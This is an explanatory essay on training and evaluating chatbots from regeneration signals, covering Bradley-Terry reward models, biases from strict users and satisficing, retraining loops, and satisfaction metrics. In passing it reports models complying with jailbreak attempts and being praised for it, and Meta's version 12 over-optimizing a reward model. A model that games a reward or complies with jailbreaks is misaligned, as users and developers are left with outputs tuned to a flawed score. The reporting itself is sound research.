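Signals of user dissatisfaction are attractive for training because they are plentiful. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a training method based on them, points out that users produce them constantly as they refine poor outputs, whereas ideal reference answers are often rare.

Developers can also label responses individually instead of in pairs. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, labelled every regenerated response on the Chai app as bad and every other response as acceptable. This rule includes the responses that people accepted immediately, which pairs leave out. But some kinds of request attract more retries than others, regardless of the quality of the response. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, list regenerating among the user signals available for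 Meta's chat characters. They found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied widely between kinds of conversation, so a reward model could predict the labels by recognising the kind of conversation. Pairs remove that shortcut because both responses answer the same prompt.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers commonly fit reward models to pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score $s$. The chance that response $i$ beats response $j$ is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

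$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1.1 gives 75%. For each pair, the training loss is $-\ln P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$, which is large when the model scores the rejected response higher. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss. If the data contain only responses A and B, and A wins a share $w$ of the pairs, the best-fitting difference is

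$$s_A - s_B = \ln\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

The reward model's loss treats each pair as a judgment between two responses. It has no term for how the pair was produced or how many other pairs the same person supplied.

### One user who judges each draw independently

In a constructed example, the model produces responses A and B equally often for one prompt. One user keeps A with probability $a_A$ and B with probability $a_B$, judges each response independently of earlier ones, and regenerates until they keep one. The average of $a_A$ and $a_B$ is $\bar a$.

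The kept response is $i$ with probability $a_i/(2\bar a)$. Before keeping it, the user rejects an average of $(1-\bar a)/\bar a$ draws, and each rejected draw is $j$ with probability $(1-a_j)/[2(1-\bar a)]$. Multiplying these three quantities gives the expected number of pairs per session in which $i$ beats $j$:

$$\frac{a_i(1-a_j)}{4\bar a^2}.$$

The denominator is the same in both directions, so it cancels from the odds:

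$$\frac{\text{pairs won by A}}{\text{pairs won by B}} = \frac{a_A(1-a_B)}{a_B(1-a_A)} = \frac{a_A}{a_B} \times \frac{1-a_B}{1-a_A}.$$

This is the odds ratio of acceptance. If the user accepts A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3, the first factor is 2 and the second is 1.75, so the odds are 3.5. A wins 78% of the A–B pairs, and the reward model learns to score A higher than B by $\ln 3.5$, or 1.25. Two-thirds of the kept responses are A, although the model produces A only half the time, but the pairs still give a sensible score. The odds would be the same if the model produced A far more often than B, because every A–B pair needs one of each, whichever comes first.

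A stricter or more lenient user can also fit this pattern. Suppose a second user accepts A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.72. The odds ratio is again 3.5, so mixing the two users' pairs doesn't change the result, even though the stricter user supplies more than five times as many A–B pairs per session.

Medical statisticians have studied similar data, in which records come in groups whose size is related to the outcome. In one example from *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014), pregnant animals that are especially sensitive to a toxin have smaller litters and more pups with birth defects. Some of the methods in the review compare members only within each group. If an effect is the same in every group, these methods recover it even when the groups differ in size and general level. Regeneration breaks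 one of the methods' usual assumptions, because the length of a session fixes which draw the user accepted. The cancellation above still gives the same protection against differences in how strict users are, but not against users disagreeing about which response is better.

### When a strict minority disagrees

In a second constructed example, 90% of users like both responses but slightly favour B, accepting A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.99. The other 10% are hard to please and favour A, accepting it with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1. The model again produces A and B equally often, each user has one session, and all users regenerate until they accept a response.

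The average acceptance probability is 0.97 in the large group and 0.3 in the small one. Putting these figures into the formula for 1,000 sessions gives the following expected numbers of pairs:

| | 900 lenient users | 100 strict users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kept, B rejected | 2.3 | 125.0 | 127.3 |
| B kept, A rejected | 11.8 | 13.9 | 25.7 |
| Share of pairs won by A | 16% | 90% | 83% |

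Response A wins 83% of the pairs although 90% of users favour B, because the strict 10% of users supply 91% of the pairs. The lenient users rarely reject a response, so their preference for B hardly enters the data. A reward model trained on the log scores A about 1.6 higher than B. Ten times as many sessions would produce the same gap with a smaller margin of error.

The strict users arguably deserve some extra weight, since they dislike B strongly and the others barely mind A. But neither maximising acceptance nor following the majority justifies odds of five to one for A. On first draws, the whole population accepts A 90.5% of the time and B 90.1%, so a developer who wants to maximise acceptance would be almost indifferent between them. A developer who wants to follow the majority would choose B.

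Ordinary annotation also has to combine the preferences of people who disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry learning does this by Borda count when people differ in ways the data don't record. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same connection for annotators who give conflicting labels. With only two responses, Borda count is a simple majority vote. If each of the 1,000 users compared A and B side by side once, with the odds implied by their acceptance probabilities, B would win 77% of the comparisons. In the regeneration log it wins 17%, because users cast a vote each time they reject a response.

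The strict users may also use the product more. *Preference Data on a Budget* (2026), a post on the practitioner blog tianpan.co, warns that people who regenerate often differ systematically from those who don't, and that training on their signals overfits to heavy users. It offers no measurements, but a bias toward heavy users is plausible. If each strict user in the example had three times as many sessions as each lenient user, A's share of the pairs would rise from 83% to 88%.

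### Missing pairs and repeated winners

A prompt whose first response everyone accepts produces no pairs. In the earlier log of 1,000 sessions, easy prompts have an acceptance probability of 0.9 and hard ones 0.1. Half of the sessions end at the first draw and produce no pairs. The 500 easy sessions produce about 56 pairs in total and the 500 hard ones about 4,500, so nearly 99% of the pairs come from hard prompts.

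A reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it will mostly learn what people want when the chatbot is struggling. More sessions would eventually supply some pairs for a common easy prompt, since users occasionally reject even a response that is accepted 99 times in 100. But the proportions of pairs from easy and hard prompts would stay the same. More sessions also wouldn't produce a pair for a prompt that only one person ever sends, if that person accepts the first response.

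Giving each session equal weight doesn't account for sessions without a pair either. They are groups with no records, and *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* points out that such groups play no part whether an analyst weights by group or by record.

Long sessions create a separate problem, because all their pairs have the same winner. Among the hard prompts, the 35% of sessions that run past ten draws supply 74% of the pairs. If someone keeps the twentieth draw, the log gains 19 pairs from a single act of keeping. For one user who judges draws independently, the chance that the kept response is $y_i$, given the full set of $N$ draws in the session, is

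$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_N}},$$

where each score is the log odds of acceptance. The session is one choice among $N$ responses. Splitting it into $N-1$ pairs doesn't bias the scores in this favourable case, but it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. More data does help here, provided it means more sessions. An analyst who has 4,500 pairs from 500 sessions should judge the uncertainty by the 500.

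Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a dataset with a similar structure for image generation. Their app shows two images for a prompt and asks the user to choose one or declare a tie. It then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and repeats this until the user changes the prompt. They collected 968,965 rankings from 66,798 prompts and 6,394 users, or about 15 rankings per prompt and 152 per user. An image that survives several rounds wins several pairs. To stop a few prompts from dominating, they weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt appeared. This doesn't even out the users, so someone who enters many prompts still counts many times. *FestDPO* (2026) still trains on version 2 of the dataset, which has 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts.

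### A verdict against a standard

Pick-a-Pic has one clear advantage over a regenerate button, because the user sees both images before choosing. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response in preference data is only better than the alternatives the person saw. Someone who regenerates rejects the first response before the second one exists, so they are comparing it with what they hoped for. Turning the two responses into a preference pair treats that judgment as a comparison between them.

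Suppose a user would rate responses from 0 to 10 and keeps the first one rated 6 or above. If a 5 comes first and a 6 second, the resulting pair correctly ranks the 6 higher. If a 9 comes first, the user keeps it and there is no pair. This user will never produce a pair between a 6 and a 9, because either one ends the session. They also won't produce a pair between a 2 and a 5 unless they give up and settle for one of them. Their pairs otherwise only separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones, and more sessions from the same user won't change that. Learning that a 9 beats a 6 requires data from someone whose standard lies between them. Comparisons among good responses therefore come from the most demanding users, which helps if they share everyone's taste but otherwise causes the failure in the two-group example.

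Economists call this way of choosing satisficing. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) studies a person who considers only the first few options in a sequence and looks for one that meets a threshold. In its example, the person prefers a to b, b to c and c to d, looks at two options, and will settle for b or better. With the same preferences, they choose c from one sequence and a from another because the options are in a different order. *Decisions over Sequences* contrasts this with an earlier model by Rubinstein, in which a person who finds nothing satisfactory takes the last option on the list.

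Rubinstein's version fits a tired chat user. If the user with a standard of 6 receives a 5, a 4 and a 3, then gives up and keeps the 3, the pairs rank it above the other two. Giving up also weakens the favourable example. If the user who accepts A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3 always keeps the second draw, the odds that a pair ranks A above B fall from 3.5 to 1.75, because the kept response is now an ordinary draw and only the rejection is informative.

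The pairs can still favor the better response on average. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for adapting a model to a user from feedback in past conversations, assumes only that a user's intervention raises satisfaction on average, not in every conversation. Plain regeneration meets this assumption even though the model learns nothing from the rejection. If ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a user who rejects anything below 6 rejects responses that average 3, while the next draw averages 5. The new response is better on average only because the rejected ones were worse than usual.

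### Users who don't press the button

Keeping a response is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for copying. A user copies a response only if they like it and bother to copy it, so an uncopied response may still be good. The likelihood of copying also varies between responses, since people often copy good factual answers into documents but rarely copy chat, however much they enjoy it.

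With regeneration, the kept response is the ambiguous one. A regenerated response has at least prompted someone to act, but a user may keep a response because they like it or because they don't want to wait for another. Suppose a user dislikes A 40% of the time and B 70% of the time, but regenerates only one disliked response in five. The recorded acceptance probabilities are then 0.92 for A and 0.86 for B, and the odds ratio in favour of A falls from 3.5 to 1.9.

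Unequal effort can even reverse the order. If A responses are short and quick to regenerate while B responses are long and slow, the user might retry half of the A responses they dislike but still only a fifth of the B responses they dislike. B then wins 61% of the pairs, although the user dislikes it far more often. Collecting more of these logs would only measure the wrong preference more precisely. These rates are invented, but reasoning models do have long waits, so any log that mixes fast and slow responses is worth checking for a bias toward the slow ones.

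### Other reasons for regenerating

People press the button for many reasons besides disliking a response, and each changes the meaning of the pair.

Some users regenerate a response because of an error. In *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user says they often regenerated GPT-4's responses because of server problems. ChatGPT then asked whether the new response was better or worse, although the user had seen only an error message before it. Another poster reports the same fault after network failures in *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, and adds that "better" could refer to speed or to content. The wording of such questions can affect the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues found in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that changing only the question significantly shifted people's recorded preferences in some of their experiments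 on paths through a simple driving game.

The Pipkin data may contain a related fault. In one displayed row, the rejected response is just "[Make your own/prompt it]", which looks like a placeholder from a role-play template. Such rows are easy to discard if someone notices them. A network failure is harder to spot when the server logs a complete response that the user never saw. Even with more data, random failures still shrink the learned difference between responses towards zero, and failures that affect long responses more often still lead the reward model to prefer short ones.

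Other users regenerate because they want variety. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives the example of a user who asked for 20 summer-camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, and then for "20 more". It classifies the last message as a re-attempt without feedback, but the user may have liked the second list and wanted a longer one. This user typed the request, but someone gathering ideas could use regenerate in the same way, and a useful list would then be recorded as the rejected response.

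Curiosity has a milder effect if it doesn't depend on the response. Suppose the user in the favourable example regenerates 30% of the responses they would otherwise have kept, just to see what else the model produces. The recorded acceptance probabilities fall to 0.42 and 0.21. A is still twice as likely as B to end a session, so the order is still right, but rejections are weaker evidence of quality and the odds fall from 3.5 to 2.7. If people are most curious after a good response, perhaps because a good poem makes them want another, A could lose some or all of its lead. Collecting more logs of the same kind would not distinguish the two kinds of curiosity.

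A user may also regenerate to get a different kind of response. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes a menu offering "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise", and the user's choice goes to the model as feedback. If the log stores only the original prompt, a user who asked for a shorter version appears to have preferred the shorter of two responses to the same request. In *Add ability to regenerate answer with different model like ChatGPT does*, a post on the search company Kagi's feedback site, the poster requests a way to compare models on one prompt. Pairs from such a feature would compare two models, which is useful only if the log names them. Recording the menu option and the model would solve both problems, but collecting more pairs without those details would not.

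### Returning to an earlier draw

The rule that the last draw wins assumes that users can't go back to an earlier response, which is true in some products. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, someone replied that "Try again" replaced the previous response and that typing "regenerate" as a new message would keep both visible. However, a response to the typed request is not an independent draw. In *Do not delete new responses and keep them with the new ones*, a Venice AI user asked for both versions to remain available because people may like different things about each.

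Where the older versions remain, a user might look at four responses and return to the second. The last-draw rule would then create three pairs won by the fourth response, including one that ranks it above the response the user chose. In the correct pairs, the second response beats the first, third and fourth. These pairs are also better evidence than most regeneration data, because the user saw all four responses before choosing. A log can supply them if it records which version was on screen at the end, but if it records only the order of generation, the error recurs whenever a user goes back.

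## What happens to a model trained on these choices?

Biased labels can still improve a chatbot if they favour the better response more often than not. To find out whether labels from regeneration help, a company has to train a chatbot on them and test it with users. Repeating the process may change the result, because a small bias in one round of training can grow when the next round starts from the previous round's output.

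### Chai's live tests

Irvine and colleagues ran such a test in 2023 on the Chai app, where people chat with fictional characters. The chatbot was GPT-J, a long-outdated 6-billion-parameter model, which they had tuned on novels. Their retry rate is the share of responses that users regenerated at least once, so regenerating a response five times counts the same as regenerating it once.

Chai's retry label marks a response as bad if the user regenerated it and acceptable otherwise. A small reward model learned to predict this label from the response and the conversation before it. The chatbot then generated four candidates for each reply, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. Another reward model learned from continuation labels, which mark a response as good if the user sent another message after it.

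Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a reward model and followed them for about twelve hours. They measured mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session. With 12 million training examples, the reward model trained on retry labels raised it by 20.6%, and the one trained on continuation labels raised it by 50.9%. In a separate test, they followed new users for 30 days and also measured retention, the share who used the app on day 30. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

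| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Continuation labels do best on conversation length, as expected, because they reward responses that keep a conversation going. Retention is a more independent measure because neither label refers to what a user does a month later. Retry labels did twice as well as continuation labels on retention. The combined label did better still, but the margins of error are about 4.5 points, so its lead over retry labels alone could be due to chance.

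Retry labels evidently contain useful information about what people want from this sort of chatbot. The gain in conversation length rose from 8.6% with 1.5 million examples to 20.6% with 12 million. But extra examples only reduce random error, and the tests could have shown the same gains even if the labels were seriously biased.

In the earlier example, 90% of users slightly favour response B and a strict 10% strongly favour A. A reward model trained on their log gives A the higher score. If the app sends the best-scoring of four candidates, A goes from 50% of replies to 94%, because the app sends B only when all four candidates are B. The retry rate on first draws then falls from 9.7% to 9.5%, which counts as an improvement in the test. The rate falls from 70% to 52.5% among the strict users but rises from 3% to 4.75% among the other 90%. Only a breakdown by type of user would reveal this,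 and Irvine and colleagues don't report one. They also had no reward model trained on corrected labels for comparison, so their results can't show how much harm any bias did.

Choosing among four candidates limits the damage a biased reward model can do. A response reaches the user only if it is one of the four, so choosing can make it at most four times as likely. Training the chatbot itself to score well with the reward model has no such limit.

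Higher engagement may also have unwanted side effects. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained similar rankers on conversations with Meta's BlenderBot and used them to choose among 20 candidates. One used a label much like Chai's continuation label and predicted whether the user would reply. It raised controversial responses from 17% to 24.5% and unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, and human judges liked its choices no better than the original chatbot's responses. Another ranker, which predicted a joyful reply of at least five words, cut controversial responses to 8.5%, and the judges preferred its choices. Provocative responses may also explain some of the extra conversation on Chai. Pang and colleagues did not test a retry label, so its side effects are unknown.

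### What typed feedback adds

Users who dislike a response often type a complaint instead of regenerating. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied these messages in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from Chatbot Arena. They read 109 conversations and marked each message after the first as praise, a complaint or neither. They defined complaints broadly, including rephrasing the request or asking for something the response left out, such as a label on a chart.

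By this definition, feedback is very common. It appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message on, it appeared in 24 of 25 messages in LMSYS and 85 of 86 in WildChat. Most of it was negative, especially late in a conversation. People who got what they wanted have less reason to keep typing, so long conversations probably over-represent requests that went badly.

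The first source of noise is error in recognising feedback. Two annotators agreed well on whether a message was praise, a complaint or neither, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For larger samples, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the fully annotated conversations, it detected only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

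Praise is also a poor guide to what a developer should train for. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both collections. In LMSYS they were also of lower quality, and many came from users who were trying to jailbreak the model (get it to answer requests it should refuse) and praised it when it complied. A developer who simply rewards responses that users praise would also reward some that the model should not have given.

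Liu and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the feedback. They first used KTO, a method that learns from individual responses marked good or bad, the same kind of label that Chai used. Vicuna, trained on LMSYS feedback, stayed at 6.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions, and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, which has harder requests from real users. Mistral, trained on WildChat feedback, improved from 3.09 to 5.08 on MT-Bench and from −19.0 to 11.7 on WildBench. But it scored much higher, 5.96 and 56.2, when it learned to imitate GPT-4o-mini's responses to random WildChat prompts. Learning from a stronger model explains much of that difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the feedback.

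A fairer comparison used the same teacher, GPT-4o-mini, for all the responses. It wrote new responses to prompts that had drawn complaints, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint. Training on responses that used the complaint gave higher MT-Bench scores in three of four comparisons but lower WildBench scores in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. On WildBench, training on random prompts also worked as well as or better than training on prompts that had drawn complaints. Regeneration pairs may have the same weakness, because they come overwhelmingly from prompts where the model struggles.

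More recent results for typed feedback are better. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a consistent advantage from using it, with scores in one comparison of 54.7% with feedback and 48.5% without. That feedback consists of specific critiques and corrections, whereas a user who presses regenerate gives no reason. Regenerating does, however, produce a second response from the same prompt and history, which a typed complaint doesn't.

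Other traces of behaviour might supply part of the missing reason. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot responses. A reward model given only the text correctly predicted which of two responses a worker preferred in 55% of cases, barely better than guessing. Adding mouse and eye movements raised this to 64%. The workers had to state a preference before they could ask another question, so the data don't over-represent people who volunteer opinions. However, Chang and colleagues used all the data to choose the 50 most useful measurements, including the comparisons they later tested on, so 64% is probably somewhat too high. They did not study regeneration, but mouse movements might help distinguish a user who read a response and rejected it from one who never read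 it.

### Repeated training on chosen responses

Irvine and colleagues left the idea of a "data fly-wheel" for later. In this loop, each improved chatbot produces the conversations that train the next. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the long-run result of such a loop in an idealised case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example was the image generator Midjourney, which shows four images for a prompt and lets the user choose one to enlarge. Enlarged images end up in public datasets, and later models may train on them.

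In their model, a user sees $K$ independent draws from the current model $p_t$ and picks draw $y_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + \dots + e^{r(y_K)}},$$

where the reward $r(y)$ measures how much users like a response. With two draws, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next model learns to reproduce the distribution of the picked responses exactly, which gives

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\; E\!\left[\frac{K e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y_1)} + \dots + e^{r(y_{K-1})}}\right].$$

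The average is over the $K-1$ other draws that compete with $y$. The factor multiplying $p_t(y)$ is above 1 for well-liked responses and below 1 for disliked ones, and never exceeds $K$.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the original model can reach. The loop keeps moving as long as users like some of the model's responses better than others. In the long run the average reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero.

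One round is easy to work out for the business-plan prompt, where the model praises the plan 40% of the time. Let $K = 2$, and let $e^{r}$ be 2 for praise and 1 for criticism, so that users pick praise two times out of three when they see one of each. Both draws are praise with probability 0.16, and the pair is mixed with probability 0.48. The share of praise among the picked responses is

$$0.16 + 0.48 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.48.$$

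The next model praises 48% of plans. The average of $e^{r}$ rises from 1.40 to 1.48, a little more than the guaranteed minimum of 1.46.

The table continues this example and applies the same loop to regeneration. In the regeneration rows, users keep all the praise and half the criticism they see, but users allowed only one retry keep the second response if they retry, whether it is praise or criticism.

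| How users choose | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of two | 40% | 48% | 56% | 79% | 96% |
| Regenerate at most once | 40% | 52% | 64% | 91% | Over 99% |
| Regenerate until satisfied | 40% | 57% | 73% | 96% | Over 99% |
| Until satisfied, with half the training data from the original model | 40% | 49% | 53% | 56% | 56% |

Regeneration fits the theory better than one might expect, given that users see one response at a time. As $K$ grows without limit, Ferbach and colleagues show, the update becomes

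$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{p_t(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{E[e^{r}]}.$$

This is the earlier formula for kept responses, $p(y)a(y)/A$, with $e^{r(y)}$ in place of the acceptance probability. A user who judges each draw separately and regenerates until satisfied changes the next model as much as one who compares an unlimited number of draws side by side and picks one. After $t$ rounds, the probability of a response is proportional to $p_0(y)\,a(y)^t$, so the responses most likely to be accepted eventually dominate, even if their advantage is slight.

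Some variety remains, because the loop converges on the original model restricted to its best-liked responses, and responses that users like equally keep their original proportions. If users have a fixed threshold and accept everything above it, the loop ends after one round, because the next model produces only acceptable responses and nobody regenerates.

Selection can also favour something nobody set out to reward. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They retrained it ten times on its own output, favouring images that a separate classifier labelled with confidence. They didn't reward any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the generated images became steadily more unequal.

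Disagreement among users becomes a more serious problem when training is repeated. In the two-group example, 90% of users slightly favour B, yet training on kept responses raises A's share from 50% to 52% in the first round. A's share reaches 69% after ten rounds, and A eventually replaces B completely.

Training through a reward model can reach the same result faster. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, a company trains the chatbot towards high scores while penalising distance from the original model. Ideally, the trained model gives response $y$ with probability proportional to $p(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$, where $p(y)$ is the response's probability under the original model, $s(y)$ is its score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The pairs in the two-group example gave A a score lead of about 1.6, so with $\beta = 1$ a single round of training would raise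 A's probability from 50% to 83%.

### How much reference data keeps a model in place?

A company can slow or stop the drift by mixing in reference data that users did not select. This could be text that people wrote or a fixed sample of the original model's first draws. Let $\eta$ be the share of the training data that consists of chosen responses. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if $\eta$ is below $1/K$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the reference never exceeds

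$$\ln \frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta K}.$$

Users still gain something, because the average of $e^{r}$ stays above its level in the reference data. With two draws to choose from and a third of the data selected, the bound is 0.69 nats. With these settings, the loop in the praise example settles at 44% praise, only 0.003 nats from the original 40%, so the bound can be much larger than the actual shift.

$K$ appears in this result because picking one of $K$ draws can make a response at most $K$ times as common. When users regenerate until satisfied, the limit is $1/A$, where $A$ is the chance that they keep a draw from the reference model. That chance doesn't fall in later rounds, since each round favours responses that users keep. The same argument therefore gives a bound of

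$$\ln \frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta/A}, \qquad \eta < A.$$

In the table's last row, $A$ is 0.7 and $\eta$ is 0.5, so the condition holds, and praise settles at 56%. If users keep only one draw in ten, the loop is guaranteed to settle only if reference data makes up more than 90% of the mixture, though it may settle with less.

Saved conversations with earlier users are not suitable reference data. They contain the responses those users kept, so they bring back the selection bias that the company wants to dilute.

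### Dishonest users, other models and changing tastes

Ferbach and colleagues assume that everyone's choices follow one fixed reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) also allows for people whose choices follow a different reward, such as users whom a competitor pays to spoil the data. The average true reward still rises if the two rewards are positively correlated across the model's responses, but it may fall if the correlation is negative, and adding real data is not enough to prevent this.

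In the pick-one-of-two example, suppose a share $\phi$ of the choices come from saboteurs who pick criticism whenever they can. Praise then wins a mixed pair with probability $(1-\phi) \times \frac{2}{3}$, which drops below one half once $\phi$ exceeds a quarter. A minority can reverse the loop because saboteurs always pick criticism from a mixed pair, while honest users pick praise only two-thirds of the time.

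Ordinary users can have a similar effect. Those who pick at random only slow the loop down. But users who keep a slow response to avoid another wait are in effect choosing by generation speed, and if the slow responses are also worse, these users' choices correlate negatively with quality.

Models also learn from each other's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train partly on each other's chosen responses. A model on its own moves closer to users' tastes as the share of human-chosen data grows. In the paper's two-model simulation, more human selection for the first model also helped the second when the link between them was weak, but made the second worse when the link was strong.

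They also construct an example, with one model that writes captions and another that generates images, in which more selection harms the caption model itself. This is weaker evidence because they calculate the harm at an equilibrium that retraining would move ever further away from. One full pass through both models multiplies some deviations from that equilibrium by about −1.6. The formula allows more selection to harm the caption model, but this example doesn't show that training would lead to that result. Their general result on convergence requires enough real data in every round.

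This kind of mixing already happens with chat data. Liu and colleagues trained Vicuna and Mistral on responses from GPT-4o-mini, and anyone can train on the kept responses in a public collection such as WildChat.

Users' tastes may change too. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences move a little towards the model's average output after each round. Without reference data, whichever type of output has a large enough early advantage can take over. The researchers retrained an image generator for 20 rounds on images that simulated users chose. When those users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%, and when they initially preferred cats, cats took over. When 90% of the training data came from the original photographs, the ten classes stayed roughly equal with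 either initial preference.

Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data leads to the same outcome whatever the starting point, but their condition is extremely strict. The simulated users in their experiment could favour one image over another by up to about 150 to 1. With preferences that strong, the theorem allows about one chosen image in ten billion, but the experiment used one in ten, so the theorem doesn't cover the stability they observed. Even if users never favoured any response by more than two to one, the theorem would require chosen responses to make up less than 5% of the data.

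Chat users might get bored with the kind of response they are shown, rather than growing to prefer it, or they might expect more as the model improves. If a threshold user's standard rises, they go back to regenerating responses that were acceptable last month, and a loop that had finished starts again.

### How real training differs

Regeneration logs meet some of the theory's assumptions. The responses are roughly independent draws if the model, prompt and history stay the same, and a user who judges each response separately until satisfied matches the case of unlimited $K$. Users who give up or tire don't match it exactly, but their choices still push the model in the same direction, as the row for a single retry shows. The assumption that all users share one fixed taste is much less realistic.

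The theory also assumes that each new model reproduces the distribution of chosen responses exactly. But many chat prompts occur only once, so a model has to generalise from the responses users kept for other prompts. A broad preference, such as one for praise, could spread to nearly everything the model writes, while a user's liking for one particular sonnet probably wouldn't.

Companies don't have to train on kept responses alone, either. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta produced 15 versions of a model for its chat characters, training each new version partly on recent conversations. They trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down and written feedback. Regeneration was not among them. They used only continuing and thumbs up, and only to select training examples. They found user signals noisy even after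 heavy filtering, so their main reward came from annotators who compared responses. Regeneration could still affect the data indirectly, if the conversation histories used as prompts contain only the responses users kept.

Meta used live tests as a check from outside the loop. Seven of the eight versions it tested after launch increased engagement, but version 12 did not. The reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, the number of people engaging barely changed and the amount each engaged fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had also begun to overuse emoji. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too strongly for a reward model fitted to user conversations. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, and engagement grew again with the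 next three versions.

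## How does regeneration change satisfaction rates and model rankings?

Companies evaluate new models using what users do and say, as Meta did when it found the problems with version 12 in a live test. Regeneration also affects these evaluations, because a dissatisfied user can replace a bad response before anyone counts it. The size of the effect depends on which of four measures of satisfaction a company reports.

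### Four measures of satisfaction

First-draw approval is the share of first draws that users find acceptable. Kept-response approval is the share of kept responses that users find acceptable. Session success is the share of sessions in which the user gets an acceptable response before stopping. The fourth quantity is the retry rate, and companies often take a low rate as a sign of satisfaction.

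Suppose users accept a draw from model P with probability 0.5 and a draw from model Q with probability 0.8, whatever the prompt. They take up to four draws and stop at the first acceptable one. With acceptance probability $A$ and at most $k$ draws, session success is

$$1-(1-A)^k.$$

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| First-draw approval | 50% | 80% |
| Retry rate, over original requests | 50% | 20% |
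| Session success | 93.8% | 99.8% |
| Kept-response approval, if users leave after four rejections | 100% | 100% |
| Kept-response approval, if users settle for the fourth draw | 93.8% | 99.8% |
| Average draws per session | 1.88 | 1.25 |

The 30-point gap between P and Q on first draws shrinks to 6 points in session success. It disappears in kept-response approval if users who reject four draws leave without keeping any. P still fails far more often than Q, in one session out of 16 compared with one in 625. But failures are so rare that an analyst would need about 3.6 times as many sessions to tell the models apart as confidently as with first draws.

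Regeneration narrows the gap in session success between good models and widens it between poor ones. A small increase in the acceptance rate $A$ raises session success by $k(1-A)^{k-1}$ times as much, where $k$ is the number of draws. With four draws, this factor is 2.9 at $A = 0.1$ and 0.03 at $A = 0.8$, and it falls below 1 once $A$ passes about 0.37. For example, acceptance rates of 10% and 20% become success rates of 34% and 59%.

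Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, measured this narrowing on mathematics problems. He compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, with an automatic checker in place of a user. For each problem he sampled $n = 256$ responses, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated the chance that $k$ responses picked from them at random would include a correct one:

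$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

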